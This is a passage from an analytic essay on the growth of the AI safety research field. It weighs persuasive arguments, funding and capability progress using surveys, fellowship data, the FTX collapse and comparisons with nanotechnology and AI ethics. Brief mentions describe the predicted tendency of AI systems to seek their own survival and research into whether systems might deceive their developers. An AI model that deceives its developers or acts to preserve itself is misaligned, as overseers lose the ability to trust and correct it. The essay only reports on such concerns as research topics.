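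Following the same people avoids this problem. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues recontacted all 352 of the 2016 respondents. Eighty-four replied, and the team could match 49 of them to their earlier answers. These 49 expected human-level AI in 2076, 14 years later than they had said in 2016, whereas newly contacted researchers gave about the same date as the 2016 sample. The group was too small for the difference to be statistically significant, but the result still shows why a stable average from changing samples is weak evidence that individuals' views were stable.

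AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024 and was still preparing the results for publication in October 2025. The published surveys therefore cover only ChatGPT's first year and do not show how researchers have responded to the much more capable systems built since.

### What happens when people hear the arguments

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, 92 of them chosen from people who had submitted papers to two large machine learning conferences. Gates asked what they thought of the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems will have an incentive to prevent people from switching them off. The researchers were fairly evenly divided on both. About three quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment.

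Five or six months after the interviews, 51% told Gates that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. The follow-up finished before ChatGPT came out, so ChatGPT's release cannot explain these answers. Talking about the arguments apparently influenced some researchers. But there was no comparison group, and some people may have given polite answers to an interviewer who had spent most of an hour with them.

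The interviews also suggest why progress might make the same conversation more effective. Researchers who accepted the arguments usually thought very advanced AI was possible. Of the 55 whom Gates asked about working on alignment, 13 were potentially interested. Some of the others said they would need to see examples of the problem in current systems. Many such examples later appeared in capable language models.

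A randomised experiment would give a clearer answer than interviews. Severin Field included a small one in a survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Field randomly assigned each person one of four readings: an excerpt by Russell about alignment, an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy about dangerous technologies, a vivid account of near-future AI by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. Field asked for their opinions before and after the reading.

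The readings made no statistically significant difference. Field's suggestion that the experts had settled worldviews that a short text could not shift may be right, but the experiment was too small to test it. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 for each reading, and their answers on a five-point scale typically varied by about 1.2 points around the average. With such small groups, a simple comparison of two readings would have a good chance of detecting a difference only if it were about one point or more. Few five-minute texts move professionals that far on a subject they know. A smaller effect could gradually build a field but would easily go unnoticed in this experiment.

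Field's survey also found that many experts did not know the main ideas of AI safety. Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. The term refers to the tendency, predicted by Bostrom and Russell, of machines with almost any goal to seek resources and their own survival. People who knew the term were somewhat less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. Field concludes that ignorance of the research may explain much of the scepticism.

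This correlation supports the ideas explanation only if reading about AI safety produces concern, and the cause may run the other way. Bengio became worried and then read more about AI safety, and in a survey he would appear as a well-informed person who was worried. The correlation was also weak, at −0.23, which means familiarity with the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Some of that may come from the safety researchers who made up 9% of the sample, most of whom Field had recruited through an AI safety fellowship. Ignorance of the terms did not prevent general concern either, since 77% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

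Newcomers may be easier to persuade. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and took questions from the physicist Greg Kestin and the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers 89 people gave before and after the event. Respondents chose a probability range for human extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies went largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the range around 50% to the range around 70%.

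| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% |

Kestin and Soares had no comparison group, and one of them was the speaker. The survey was anonymous, but the audience knew what answer he hoped for, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. The pattern still makes sense if arguments have most of their effect the first time people hear them. In that case, the same literature could have recruited many of the field's early members and yet have little effect on experts who have known it for years.

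Before the talk, people who had heard little about the arguments gave much the same estimates of the risk as those who had heard a lot. Something else had apparently already worried those who had heard little, such as their own experience of AI or the news. The whole audience had chosen to attend an evening talk with an alarming title, so their estimates are weak evidence about the general public.

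### How people say they joined the field

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed about 200 people, most of them involved or interested in longtermist work, which aims to improve the distant future and includes much of AI safety. According to Eli Rose's write-up of the results, respondents divided credit among the largest influences on the good they expected to do, giving roughly 40% to organisations, 30% to conversations and other contact with particular people, 15% to books and other writing, and 10% to meetup groups and online discussion platforms.

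The little credit given to writing does not rule out the ideas explanation, because organisations and friends also pass on ideas. Someone who hears Bostrom's argument from a careers adviser may credit the adviser's organisation rather than the book. The role of money is also hidden. Grants paid for much of what these organisations did, but a student who benefits from an advice session may never learn who paid for it.

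Open Philanthropy's survey did not include AI progress as a category. Open Philanthropy wanted to know which community-building efforts to fund, so it asked about 34 organisations, writings and groups connected with effective altruism. A respondent could perhaps have credited progress by naming OpenAI, which was on the list and scored fairly well, but someone influenced by OpenAI's safety team or reputation would have given the same answer. The survey can help a funder choose between a book and a student group, but it cannot show how the influence of either compares with that of GPT-3.

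Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, a larger survey of effective altruists, 12.8% said they had first heard of the movement through 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, but 50.7% said the organisation had been important in getting them involved. The first figure is about a quarter of the second, so using it to measure the organisation's influence would understate that influence. The same series of surveys found that support for AI risk as a cause had risen by 2020, so the shift within effective altruism was under way well before ChatGPT.

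Both surveys mostly reached people who had joined the field, and Rose acknowledges that Open Philanthropy's survey mainly records success stories. If a thousand students read a book, ten joined the field because of it, and a hundred decided that its readers were cranks, a survey of the field would reach the ten but none of the hundred. Rose's respondents had mostly encountered the influences they credited between 2015 and 2018, so they were also recalling events from two to five years earlier. In the meantime, their friends and colleagues had given them a shared story about how people join.

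Even researchers with perfect memories would have trouble dividing credit between causes. When a demonstration makes an old argument believable, both deserve credit, but people tend to name only the demonstration because that is when they noticed their opinion changing. Bengio's account is useful mainly because he also described the book that had not changed his work three years earlier.

### A better test

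A stronger study would assign both arguments and demonstrations at random. Researchers could recruit several thousand machine learning students who know little about AI safety and divide them into four groups. One group would read the main arguments, another would spend an hour with the newest AI system, a third would do both and the fourth would do neither. Comparing the third group with the others would show whether arguments and demonstrations reinforce each other.

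Such a study would need about 1,100 people to detect an average shift of a fifth of a point from the arguments, if opinions vary as much as they did in Field's survey. It would need about 4,500 to detect an interaction of the same size, because that requires comparing four smaller groups. It would also need to track what people did, such as whether they applied for safety jobs or published safety papers, since Gates found that far fewer people changed their work than changed their beliefs.

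No experiment of this kind can recreate the conditions of 2016 or 2022. Almost every student has now used a chatbot, so a demonstration would add only a little to what they have already seen. Surveying the same people repeatedly is a more practical way to study the effect of a new advance, if the surveys begin before it arrives.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, now runs such a panel. Every month it questions AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and skilled forecasters. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts collected in April and May 2026. In the next round, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute asked members to estimate several risks under different scenarios for AI progress. Their answers can show how much more danger they would expect if AI advanced quickly, but not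 whether they would then take up safety research. The panel is also too recent to have recorded what its members thought before ChatGPT.

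## Evidence from changes in funding

A grant or a salary may determine whether scientists who accept that AI could be dangerous work on the problem. It is hard to tell how often it does, because funders look for people who already want to do the work. Research that follows a grant is therefore weak evidence that the grant caused it. Better evidence would come from seeing what similar people did without the money, or what happened when the money suddenly ran out.

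### The price of a new topic

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) contains one of the most careful estimates of how much money it takes to change what scientists work on. Myers studied applicants to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. Scientists usually propose their own projects, but the NIH also sets money aside for topics it chooses and invites applications. Myers compared the text of each invitation with scientists' earlier papers, using an algorithm that rates two documents as similar if they share many terms that are rare elsewhere. He then estimated how the chance of applying depended on this similarity and on the money available.

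Similarity to a scientist's previous work mattered far more. To move a scientist one standard deviation away from that work, the NIH would have to offer four times as much money, or about $1 million more a year, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). One standard deviation is a small move. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine on monkeys. Typical next projects, covering one standard deviation either side of the average, are a dengue vaccine trial on monkeys, a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV and a new way to monitor genetic changes in viruses. Quadrupling the money would move the virologist from one project to a neighbouring one in that range.

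The NIH did not choose its topics at random. When Zika spread in 2016 and 2017, Congress asked for research on it, and the NIH included it in an invitation. The outbreak could have drawn scientists to Zika even without the money, which would make money look more influential than it is. But NIH staff told Myers that they often used invitations for topics that few scientists were choosing for themselves, which would make money look less influential than it is. Myers adjusted for research area and year, which should reduce both problems but may not remove them.

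Funding may have more effect per dollar in AI safety than in medicine. A single piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000, while many machine learning researchers can study safety with the computers and skills they already have. Many recruits to AI safety were also students, who had no established topic to give up. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) emphasizes how expensive it is to redirect scientists once their careers have begun. However, AI companies pay machine learning researchers very well for other work, and a professor who took up AI safety in 2015 risked looking foolish, unlike a virologist who switched to dengue.

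Myers's result also suggests how capability progress could make money more effective. In 2015 most questions in AI safety were far from anything machine learning researchers did. Once thousands of them were studying language models, testing those models for dangerous behaviour required a much smaller change of topic, and a grant that would have been too small to persuade them to switch in 2015 might now be enough. Some researchers would make such a small change without a grant, which may be why most of the growth in safety papers at the big conferences came from people with no visible link to the field's funders.

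### The 2015 grants

According to Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants competition was the first to seek out mainstream academics for work on AI risk. Nearly 300 applicants competed, and 37 projects won funding. Elon Musk had capped his contribution to this round at $6 million, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. According to the institute's *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017), the grantees had published 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or taken part in 87 workshops by the end of 2016.

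Open Philanthropy considered what would have happened without its grant. Because Musk's contribution was fixed, it thought the extra projects were very unlikely to have won money from the competition. It also thought it fairly likely that some, though perhaps not most, would have found money elsewhere. Its grant therefore probably increased the total amount of research, but by less than all the extra projects combined. Open Philanthropy also hoped for wider benefits, such as making the subject more respectable. In a later review, the organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, was unsure how large those benefits were or how much its grant had contributed to them.

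Some winners were interested in AI safety before they received grants. They included a researcher at MIRI, AI Impacts (listed as a recipient in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*), and Stuart Russell, who had published his argument about misdirected machines the year before. The community was small enough that GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) had to disclose friendships, former jobs and a shared house connecting GiveWell staff with applicants. The money may have given these winners time for research they would otherwise have done slowly or not at all, but it can't have caused their interest.

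The grants seem to have appealed less to researchers with better options. Finalists heard that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and their universities could take no more than 15% for overheads. Several told Open Philanthropy that they were thinking of withdrawing because applying took too much work for such small grants. They stayed, but some applicants from leading institutions withdrew strong proposals, and deep learning was under-represented. Open Philanthropy never discussed the reasons with those who withdrew. If small grants were the reason, the withdrawals fit Myers's result, since successful researchers in a fast-moving area had the most to give up.

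About 260 applicants did not receive grants. If they went on to work on AI safety at the same rate as the winners, the grants made little difference to who joined the field. Making that comparison would require details of the losing proposals, which Open Philanthropy said it could not share.

The Future of Life Institute ran a second competition in 2018, this time on the safety of AI with general, human-like abilities. Its *2018 Annual Report* (2019) records 181 teams requesting $47 million, of which the institute awarded $2 million. The gap suggests that a shortage of money was holding research back. But applying takes little effort, and some of the rejected teams may have found funding elsewhere or done part of the work anyway.

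### Fellowships and the people who would have come anyway

Fellowships mostly recruit people early in their careers, when changing direction is easiest. MATS, one of the largest in AI safety, pays newcomers to do research for a few months under an experienced mentor. In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, the last of which ran in summer 2023. Of the 72 who replied, 78% said they were working on alignment, whether in a job, in an internship or independently, and 68% said they had published alignment research.

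Only 46% of alumni replied to the survey, which implies there were about 157 in total. The true share working on alignment could be anywhere from about 36%, if no non-respondents work on it, to 90%, if all of them do. Alumni who had left the field probably had less reason to reply, so the true share is more likely to be below the survey's 78% than above it.

Even a complete survey would not measure the programme's effect. Suppose a fellowship accepts 100 people and 80 of them later work in AI safety. If 60 of those 80 would have done so without it, the fellowship added 20 people to the field. Selectors look for skill, motivation and earlier interest in the subject, which would also help applicants enter the field on their own. Better selection can therefore raise the number of fellows who later work in AI safety even if the training becomes no more useful.

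MATS asked its alumni to estimate this difference. Among respondents, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme, though those who answered "possibly" may have been very unsure. Another 10% said the programme had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. One alumnus, a founder of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, wrote that the company would not exist without MATS. A founder is well placed to judge that, while most fellows would find it much harder to know what career they would have had without the programme. One new organisation could also matter more than dozens of ordinary placements.

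In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, evaluation specialist Laura Thomas-Walters reports that none of the 17 programmes she examined had published a comparison with rejected applicants, although at least $70 million had gone into such programmes. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety and has raised $35 million, says a quarter of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but it does not define the phrase or give the number of graduates. After her post appeared, another programme, ML4Good, published its own assessment and said it would aim to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

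Thomas-Walters thinks the most important result in the MATS survey may be that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend. She argues that people this motivated would probably have entered alignment research anyway. That is plausible, but someone willing to work unpaid with a mentor might not have managed without one. Donors paid for the office, the staff and the other fellows as well as the stipends, and respondents rated mentors and fellow participants as the most valuable parts of the programme. The survey result is therefore better evidence that the stipend mattered little to these alumni than that the programme mattered little to them. MATS also cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour for the winter of 2023–24, partly on alumni's advice, and still filled 63 places.

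Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who narrowly got into a programme with those who narrowly missed out. The two groups should be similar, because selectors cannot rank candidates precisely. Years later, researchers could use public profiles rather than people's memories to check who works in AI safety. If 70% of those just above the cutoff and 55% of those just below it worked in the field, the programme's effect near the cutoff would be about 15 percentage points.

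MATS has enough applicants to compare people who were offered places with people on the waiting list. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis that appears to use the programme's internal records, counts about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026, 120 offers and 63 people on the waiting list. With those numbers, the comparison would have a good chance of detecting an effect of a little over 20 percentage points. Detecting an effect half that size would take about four such cohorts. The comparison could still mislead, because people who narrowly miss MATS may join other fellowships. It would then measure the advantage of MATS over those programmes, and could show almost no effect even if fellowships as a group had created much of the field.

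The near-miss method also provides little evidence about the strongest fellows, who are far above the cutoff. Some commenters on the post thought a few exceptional people might account for most of a programme's value. Thomas-Walters replied that these people are also the most likely to have succeeded without it, but neither side has data to settle this.

Ryan Kidd of MATS objects to a randomised trial for a different reason. He expects AI with human-level abilities within a few years, and says that admitting weaker candidates would waste the time of volunteer mentors, who choose their own fellows. This objection doesn't apply to a study of past applicants, which wouldn't affect who is admitted. Kidd also says that Coefficient Giving has done several detailed, unpublished internal studies of MATS.

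Placing a fellow in a job adds a person to the field only if the job would otherwise have gone unfilled. If someone equally good would have taken it, the fellowship has changed who works in AI safety but not how many people do. According to an unsigned summary of a 2025 survey of MATS alumni, 32 respondents said the programme had helped them by improving their skills, 30 by strengthening their CVs, 24 through professional connections and 21 through a mentor's reference. Better skills can add to what the field produces. The other benefits may mainly help one applicant beat another, though they also help employers find good people faster. Money seems more likely to have enlarged the field where it paid for new jobs and organisations than where it prepared more candidates for existing ones.

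### November 2022

If the field depended on donors, losing a large one should have hurt it. The Future Fund, FTX's charitable arm, opened in February 2022. By the end of June it had committed about $132 million across all its causes, which included AI safety and preventing pandemics. Its staff resigned on November 10, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks later, on November 30.

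FTX's failure was unrelated to the state of AI, so it would have been a good test of how money affects AI safety's growth if nothing else had changed at the time. The table compares each explanation's predictions with what happened.

| | If money mattered most | If progress mattered most | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future Fund grantees | Shrink or close unless rescued | Find other support as interest grows | Open Philanthropy invited those affected to apply for replacement funding |
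| Fellowship places | Fall in 2023 | Rise once someone pays for them | MATS had about 39 places per programme in its first four, then 63 in winter 2023–24 |
| Technical researchers | Growth slows | Growth speeds up | About 300 in 2022 and 600 in 2025 |
| Safety papers at three conferences | Growth slows after a delay | Growth speeds up after a delay | 48 in 2022, 101 in 2023 and 370 in 2024 |

The field survived the loss of FTX, its second-largest source of expected money. This is evidence that it didn't depend on FTX, but not that it could do without donors, because Open Philanthropy was still there. Open Philanthropy did pause most new commitments of this kind in November 2022 while it reconsidered how selective to be. There are no good figures for how far total giving fell, although the Future Fund's giving went from $132 million in five months to nothing.

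FTX's collapse and ChatGPT's release also came too close together for yearly totals to separate their effects. Suppose the field would have gained 50 researchers in a normal year but actually gained 60. The collapse might have reduced that growth by 10 researchers while ChatGPT added 20, or reduced it by 60 while ChatGPT added 70. Money would be a minor influence in the first case and almost as powerful as capability progress in the second.

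The two events may also have affected each other's results. Donors who replaced FTX grants in 2023 could have been responding to ChatGPT. If so, progress hid the damage from losing FTX by attracting new money. Sam Bankman-Fried was also the best-known effective altruist in the world, and his disgrace may have put some people off a field closely tied to that movement. In terms of the lottery example, the collapse would then have reached researchers by a second route, besides the loss of money.

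Meta's share price fell by nearly two thirds during 2022, shrinking the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, AI safety's largest donor. On November 9 of that year, Meta announced that it would lay off 11,000 people, and other technology companies announced layoffs over the next few months. Some of the engineers who applied for safety jobs in 2023 may have done so because they had lost their jobs rather than because of ChatGPT.

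FTX's largest payment connected with AI safety was its 2022 investment of about $500 million in Anthropic, which employs many safety researchers. Anthropic kept the money when FTX failed because FTX had already bought the shares. The bankruptcy therefore stopped only FTX's charitable support for AI safety, which was much smaller than the investment.

Comparing organisations would be more informative than comparing years. ChatGPT's release affected every safety group at the same time, but only some groups had relied on the Future Fund. If staff numbers grew by 10% at those groups and by 40% at the others, the gap of 30 percentage points would be an estimate of the effect of losing the money. It would be accurate only if both kinds of group would otherwise have grown at the same rate. The estimate would be too low if rescue grants went to the groups that had lost the most, and too high if those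 groups had been the riskiest to begin with.

An earlier and smaller shock from cryptocurrency had increased the field's funding. Prices soared in 2017, and *Timeline of AI safety* records several donations to MIRI from people who had become rich in the boom. No impressive AI system coincided with these donations in the way that ChatGPT's release coincided with FTX's failure. But Open Philanthropy also gave MIRI $3.75 million that year, so the cryptocurrency donations may not have been the only cause of any growth in MIRI's research.

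### Safety teams at AI companies

Much of the money for safety research now comes from companies that sell AI. They can afford it because their systems became good enough to attract customers and investors. Capability progress therefore led to more safety research jobs by increasing these companies' budgets.

Companies have commercial reasons to do some safety work. A chatbot that insults customers or helps a teenager make a weapon is bad for business, whether or not later systems might escape human control. Other work, such as studying whether a future system might deceive its developers, is harder to justify by short-term revenue. The same team often does both, so it is hard to say how much of a company's safety budget to count in a history of AI safety.

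OpenAI's experience suggests that the less commercial part of AI safety is less secure. In July 2023 the company set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power it had already obtained. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to products. OpenAI's systems had become more capable and its revenue had grown over those ten months, so progress alone did not protect the team, which also needed people in charge who gave its work priority.

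Charitable money also contributed to the AI companies' progress. Paul Christiano won one of the 2015 grants for a project on how AI systems could learn human values. He was later a leading author of a 2017 paper by OpenAI and DeepMind researchers on training AI from human feedback, and OpenAI used a version of this method to make ChatGPT follow instructions. Open Philanthropy also gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Christiano would probably have worked on the problem without the 2015 grant, and OpenAI had much larger backers, so neither gift deserves much of the credit for ChatGPT. Still, safety research contributed to a product that then made the field grow, and people in the field disagree about whether training from human feedback has made AI safer on balance.

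### Government money since 2023

Governments began funding AI safety later than the early donors, but started with larger sums. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI, which became the AI Safety Institute that November. The £100 million was about 70 times what the whole field had spent in 2014. The institute's annual budget is about £66 million, roughly a quarter of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety and security in 2025. The American institute began with only about $10 million.

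The timing suggests that capability progress prompted the funding, but progress does not explain why ministers spent the money on safety. A month before announcing the taskforce, the government promised about £900 million for supercomputers and other computing facilities, a more ordinary response to impressive AI. The taskforce could recruit people who had already spent years on safety, some of them with grants and posts that donors paid for. Without them, the government might have spent more on computing or built an institute that studied only the faults of existing products.

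The gap between British and American funding supports the same conclusion. Both governments saw the same chatbots, and most of the leading companies were American, yet Britain initially gave its institute about ten times as much. Politics, budgets and the advice ministers happened to receive must account for much of that difference.

The institute's Alignment Project, which funds outside researchers, combines nearly every kind of funding in this history. It began in July 2025 with about £15 million from a coalition that included the British and Canadian governments, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. By February 2026 it had about £27 million, with new contributors including OpenAI and Microsoft, and had chosen its first 60 or so grantees. One of these grants may well lead a mathematician to take up alignment, but the project would hardly exist at this size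 if AI had not advanced since 2015. If its organisers tracked what rejected applicants went on to work on, they could learn more about the grants' effect than the 2015 funders did about theirs.

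## Evidence from comparable fields and countries

Comparisons with other fields and countries are a rough substitute for rerunning AI safety's history without the donors or without ChatGPT. If another field had similar arguments and donors but no technical progress, how much it grew is evidence of how much AI safety's growth depended on technical progress.

### Mill's methods

In *A System of Logic* (1843), the philosopher John Stuart Mill described two ways of finding causes by comparing cases. The *method of agreement* compares several cases of the same phenomenon. If they have only one other circumstance in common, that circumstance is the phenomenon's cause or effect. The *method of difference* compares a case in which the phenomenon occurred with one in which it did not. If they differ in only one other circumstance, that circumstance is the effect, the cause or an indispensable part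 of the cause. Suppose several guests fall ill after a dinner. If the only dish they all ate was the oysters, the method of agreement points to the oysters. The method of difference also points to the oysters if a guest who stayed well ate the same meal as one who fell ill, except for the oysters.

In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) studied bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine, and several other young fields to help Open Philanthropy decide how to build up research on AI risk. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84% of schools did. Historians often credit new technology, such as heart transplants, and scandals over experiments on patients. But the historian Robert Baker, whom Muehlhauser quotes, points out that Europe had equally disruptive innovations, and its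 doctors kept control of medical ethics. Baker argues that the American Medical Association left ethical questions to each doctor's conscience from 1903 through the 1970s, so when courts and politicians wanted answers, they turned to philosophers and theologians.

Europe had the technology too, which suggests that technology alone did not create the profession. The comparison doesn't prove that the doctors' silence created it, because America and Europe differed in other ways. For example, foundations and other early funders gave American bioethics $10 million to $20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s. Muehlhauser suspects the field would have grown much more slowly without this money, though he finds it hard to be sure.

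Mill doubted that his methods could settle questions about whole societies. The method of difference could show whether trade barriers make a country rich only if we had two countries alike in everything except their trade policy. No such pair exists, and Mill thought that two countries so alike would have chosen the same policy. He also saw that the method of agreement fails when one effect can have several causes. If one field grew because of donations and another because of a new law, the features they share may have had nothing to do with the growth of either field.

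Having few cases makes these problems worse. Arguments, donors and technical progress can each be present or absent, which gives eight combinations. If the three factors interact, as they may well have in AI safety, an analyst needs to see all eight, but four histories cover at most four. Adding three more factors, such as hostile experts, commercial demand and government support, raises the number to 64.

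Chance can also mislead when there are few cases to compare. In *Small N's and Big Conclusions* (1991), the sociologist Stanley Lieberson used the example of car accidents. Suppose two drivers are drunk, but only one crashes, because another car was coming. The method of difference would rule out drink as a cause, since both drivers were drunk. With thousands of drivers, the effect of drink would be obvious.

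The fields and countries being compared may also have copied one another. In 1889 the statistician Francis Galton raised this objection to a study of marriage customs in hundreds of societies. He said that neighbouring societies were not separate pieces of evidence if they had borrowed a custom from each other. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, and it matters a good deal for China because Chinese scientists read the same papers as scientists elsewhere.

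### Nanotechnology

The closest match to early AI safety is probably the worry about molecular nanotechnology, the proposed use of tiny machines to build things atom by atom. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that such machines, which he called assemblers, could make almost anything, including copies of themselves. He imagined one that copied itself every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours there would be about 68 billion of them, and with unlimited materials they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days. The danger that escaped machines would consume the living world became famous as "gray goo". The argument resembles I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, since both describe a process that grows too fast for people to react.

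In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, took the warning to a much larger audience with an essay in *Wired* magazine. So the arguments were developed and widely known. Muehlhauser writes that molecular nanotechnology also had philanthropic donors, who largely kept it going, but that it never attracted significant funding.

Another kind of nanotechnology did receive large sums. The US National Nanotechnology Initiative began in 2000, and a 2003 law authorised $3.7 billion over four years. According to Muehlhauser, the initiative largely excluded Drexler and favoured more feasible work in chemistry and materials science, which makes up most of what people now call nanotechnology. Nobody has built the kind of assembler Drexler described.

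Concern also faded because prominent scientists rejected the premise. Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in 2001 that no machine could place atoms one at a time as Drexler's designs required. The machine would have to control all the atoms around a reaction at once, he said, but the space was too small for enough mechanical fingers, and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that his designs needed no such fingers and that living cells already build proteins with molecular machines. Neither persuaded the other in their exchange in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003, but Smalley had far more standing among chemists. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering reported that they saw no evidence that anyone would develop self-copying machines in the foreseeable future. That same year Drexler himself,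 writing with Chris Phoenix, said that nanotechnology factories would not need machines that could copy themselves in the wild, so runaway replication would take a deliberate effort.

A field did form around the hazards of ordinary nanotechnology. Two specialist journals, *Nanotoxicology* and *NanoEthics*, began in 2007, and toxicologists studied whether tiny particles in consumer products could damage lungs or wildlife. Technical progress had produced particles but no assemblers, so most safety research was about the particles. In AI, progress produced systems that increasingly resembled those in the old arguments about AI risk.

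Lack of progress may not be the only reason research on runaway assemblers stayed small. Muehlhauser allows that doubtful feasibility might explain everything, but he notes that the field's advocates also made enemies. They courted the public before doing much technical work, and they spoke dismissively of chemists, who then worked to keep them out. He sees the same pattern in cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope that future doctors can revive them. One cryonicist says that scientists who study frozen tissue threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. Muehlhauser is very uncertain whether these quarrels made much difference to either field. Their effect is also hard to separate from that of the lack of progress, because a working assembler would have answered the chemists' main objection.

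Open Philanthropy's decisions allow a closer comparison, because the same donor considered the dangers of both AI and nanotechnology in the same years. Open Philanthropy (2014) asked the scientist Adam Marblestone whether molecular manufacturing was plausible, how well anyone could track progress towards it and where more funding might help. The following June, its *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) reported little consensus about whether the technology was feasible, how to develop it, or when, if ever, it might arrive. By 2016 AI was a major priority for Open Philanthropy and nanotechnology was not.

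The dangers of AI and nanotechnology were both speculative, and the same organisation was judging them, so this comparison comes closer than most to Mill's method of difference. AI had a run of striking results that nanotechnology lacked, but it also had a recent best-selling book and the support of a leading textbook author and several of Holden Karnofsky's friends. Some interest in nanotechnology risk also remained. In *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*, an effective altruist was still trying to get more people to consider working on it.

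Another branch of nanotechnology, building structures out of DNA, is better evidence that progress can determine when a field grows. The chemist Ned Seeman had the basic idea in the early 1980s and spent about 20 years building such structures, with impressive demonstrations but nothing of practical use. By the early 2000s the tools for making and examining them had become good enough for much more exciting results, and many new groups joined in. The better tools explain this timing, since the idea was already about 20 years old.

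### AI ethics

AI ethics focuses on present harms, and its arguments and most of its donors differ from those of AI safety. If it grew over the same years, something the two fields share may have caused both to grow.

The arguments for algorithmic fairness, like those for AI safety, are older than the field's growth. In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum described how software can systematically treat some people unfairly, with examples such as airline booking systems that favoured their owners' flights. Eighteen years later, Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt organised the field's first regular meeting, a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency at the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS. Annual workshops followed, and a separate conference, now called FAccT, began in 2018.

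Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2023* found that accepted submissions to FAccT grew tenfold from 2018 to 2022 and more than doubled from 2021 to 2022. All of that growth came before ChatGPT. Safety papers at the three big machine learning conferences also multiplied before ChatGPT, though from a very small number.

The money came mostly from donors with little connection to AI safety. In January 2017 the Knight Foundation, the Omidyar Network, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and others set up a $27 million fund for the ethics and governance of AI. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation and Amazon promised $20 million over three years for research on fairness. Timnit Gebru, a former leader of Google's ethical AI team, founded an institute in 2021 with $3.7 million from the Ford and MacArthur foundations and others. In October 2025 ten foundations announced a $500 million programme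 called Humanity AI. Hoffman was also one of OpenAI's original backers, so there is some overlap with AI safety's donors. The first large fund arrived more than two years after the field's first workshop, so it can't have started the field, though it may well have helped it expand.

By the method of agreement, AI itself is the obvious common cause, but AI ethics seems to owe as much to *deployment*, the use of AI in ordinary life, as to growth in what AI could do. One of its founding controversies concerned COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, found that the software had rated about 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with about 23% of white defendants who did not. The software's maker replied that its scores were equally accurate for both groups.

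Statisticians soon showed that both sides could be right. Suppose 50 people reoffend in one group of 100 and 40 in another. In both groups, the score flags 60% of the reoffenders as high risk, and 60% of the people it flags go on to reoffend. In the first group it correctly flags 30 people and wrongly flags 20 of the 50 who don't reoffend, a false alarm rate of 40%. In the second it correctly flags 24 and wrongly flags 16 of the other 60, a rate of 27%. The score is equally accurate for both groups by the first two measures but not by the third, and no adjustment can equalize all three as long as the groups reoffend at different rates and the score makes mistakes.

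This gave researchers a mathematical problem, real data and public attention, and it required no advance in AI. COMPAS dated from the late 1990s and relied on a questionnaire and fairly ordinary statistics. Other landmark work in the field depended more on progress in AI. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Gebru, tested commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. Deep learning had made such products much more common by then. The error rate was as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

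The difference between capability and deployment also matters for AI safety. ChatGPT was only a moderate improvement on models that OpenAI already offered to programmers, but anyone could use it for free. Some of the attention that followed may have been a response to its spread.

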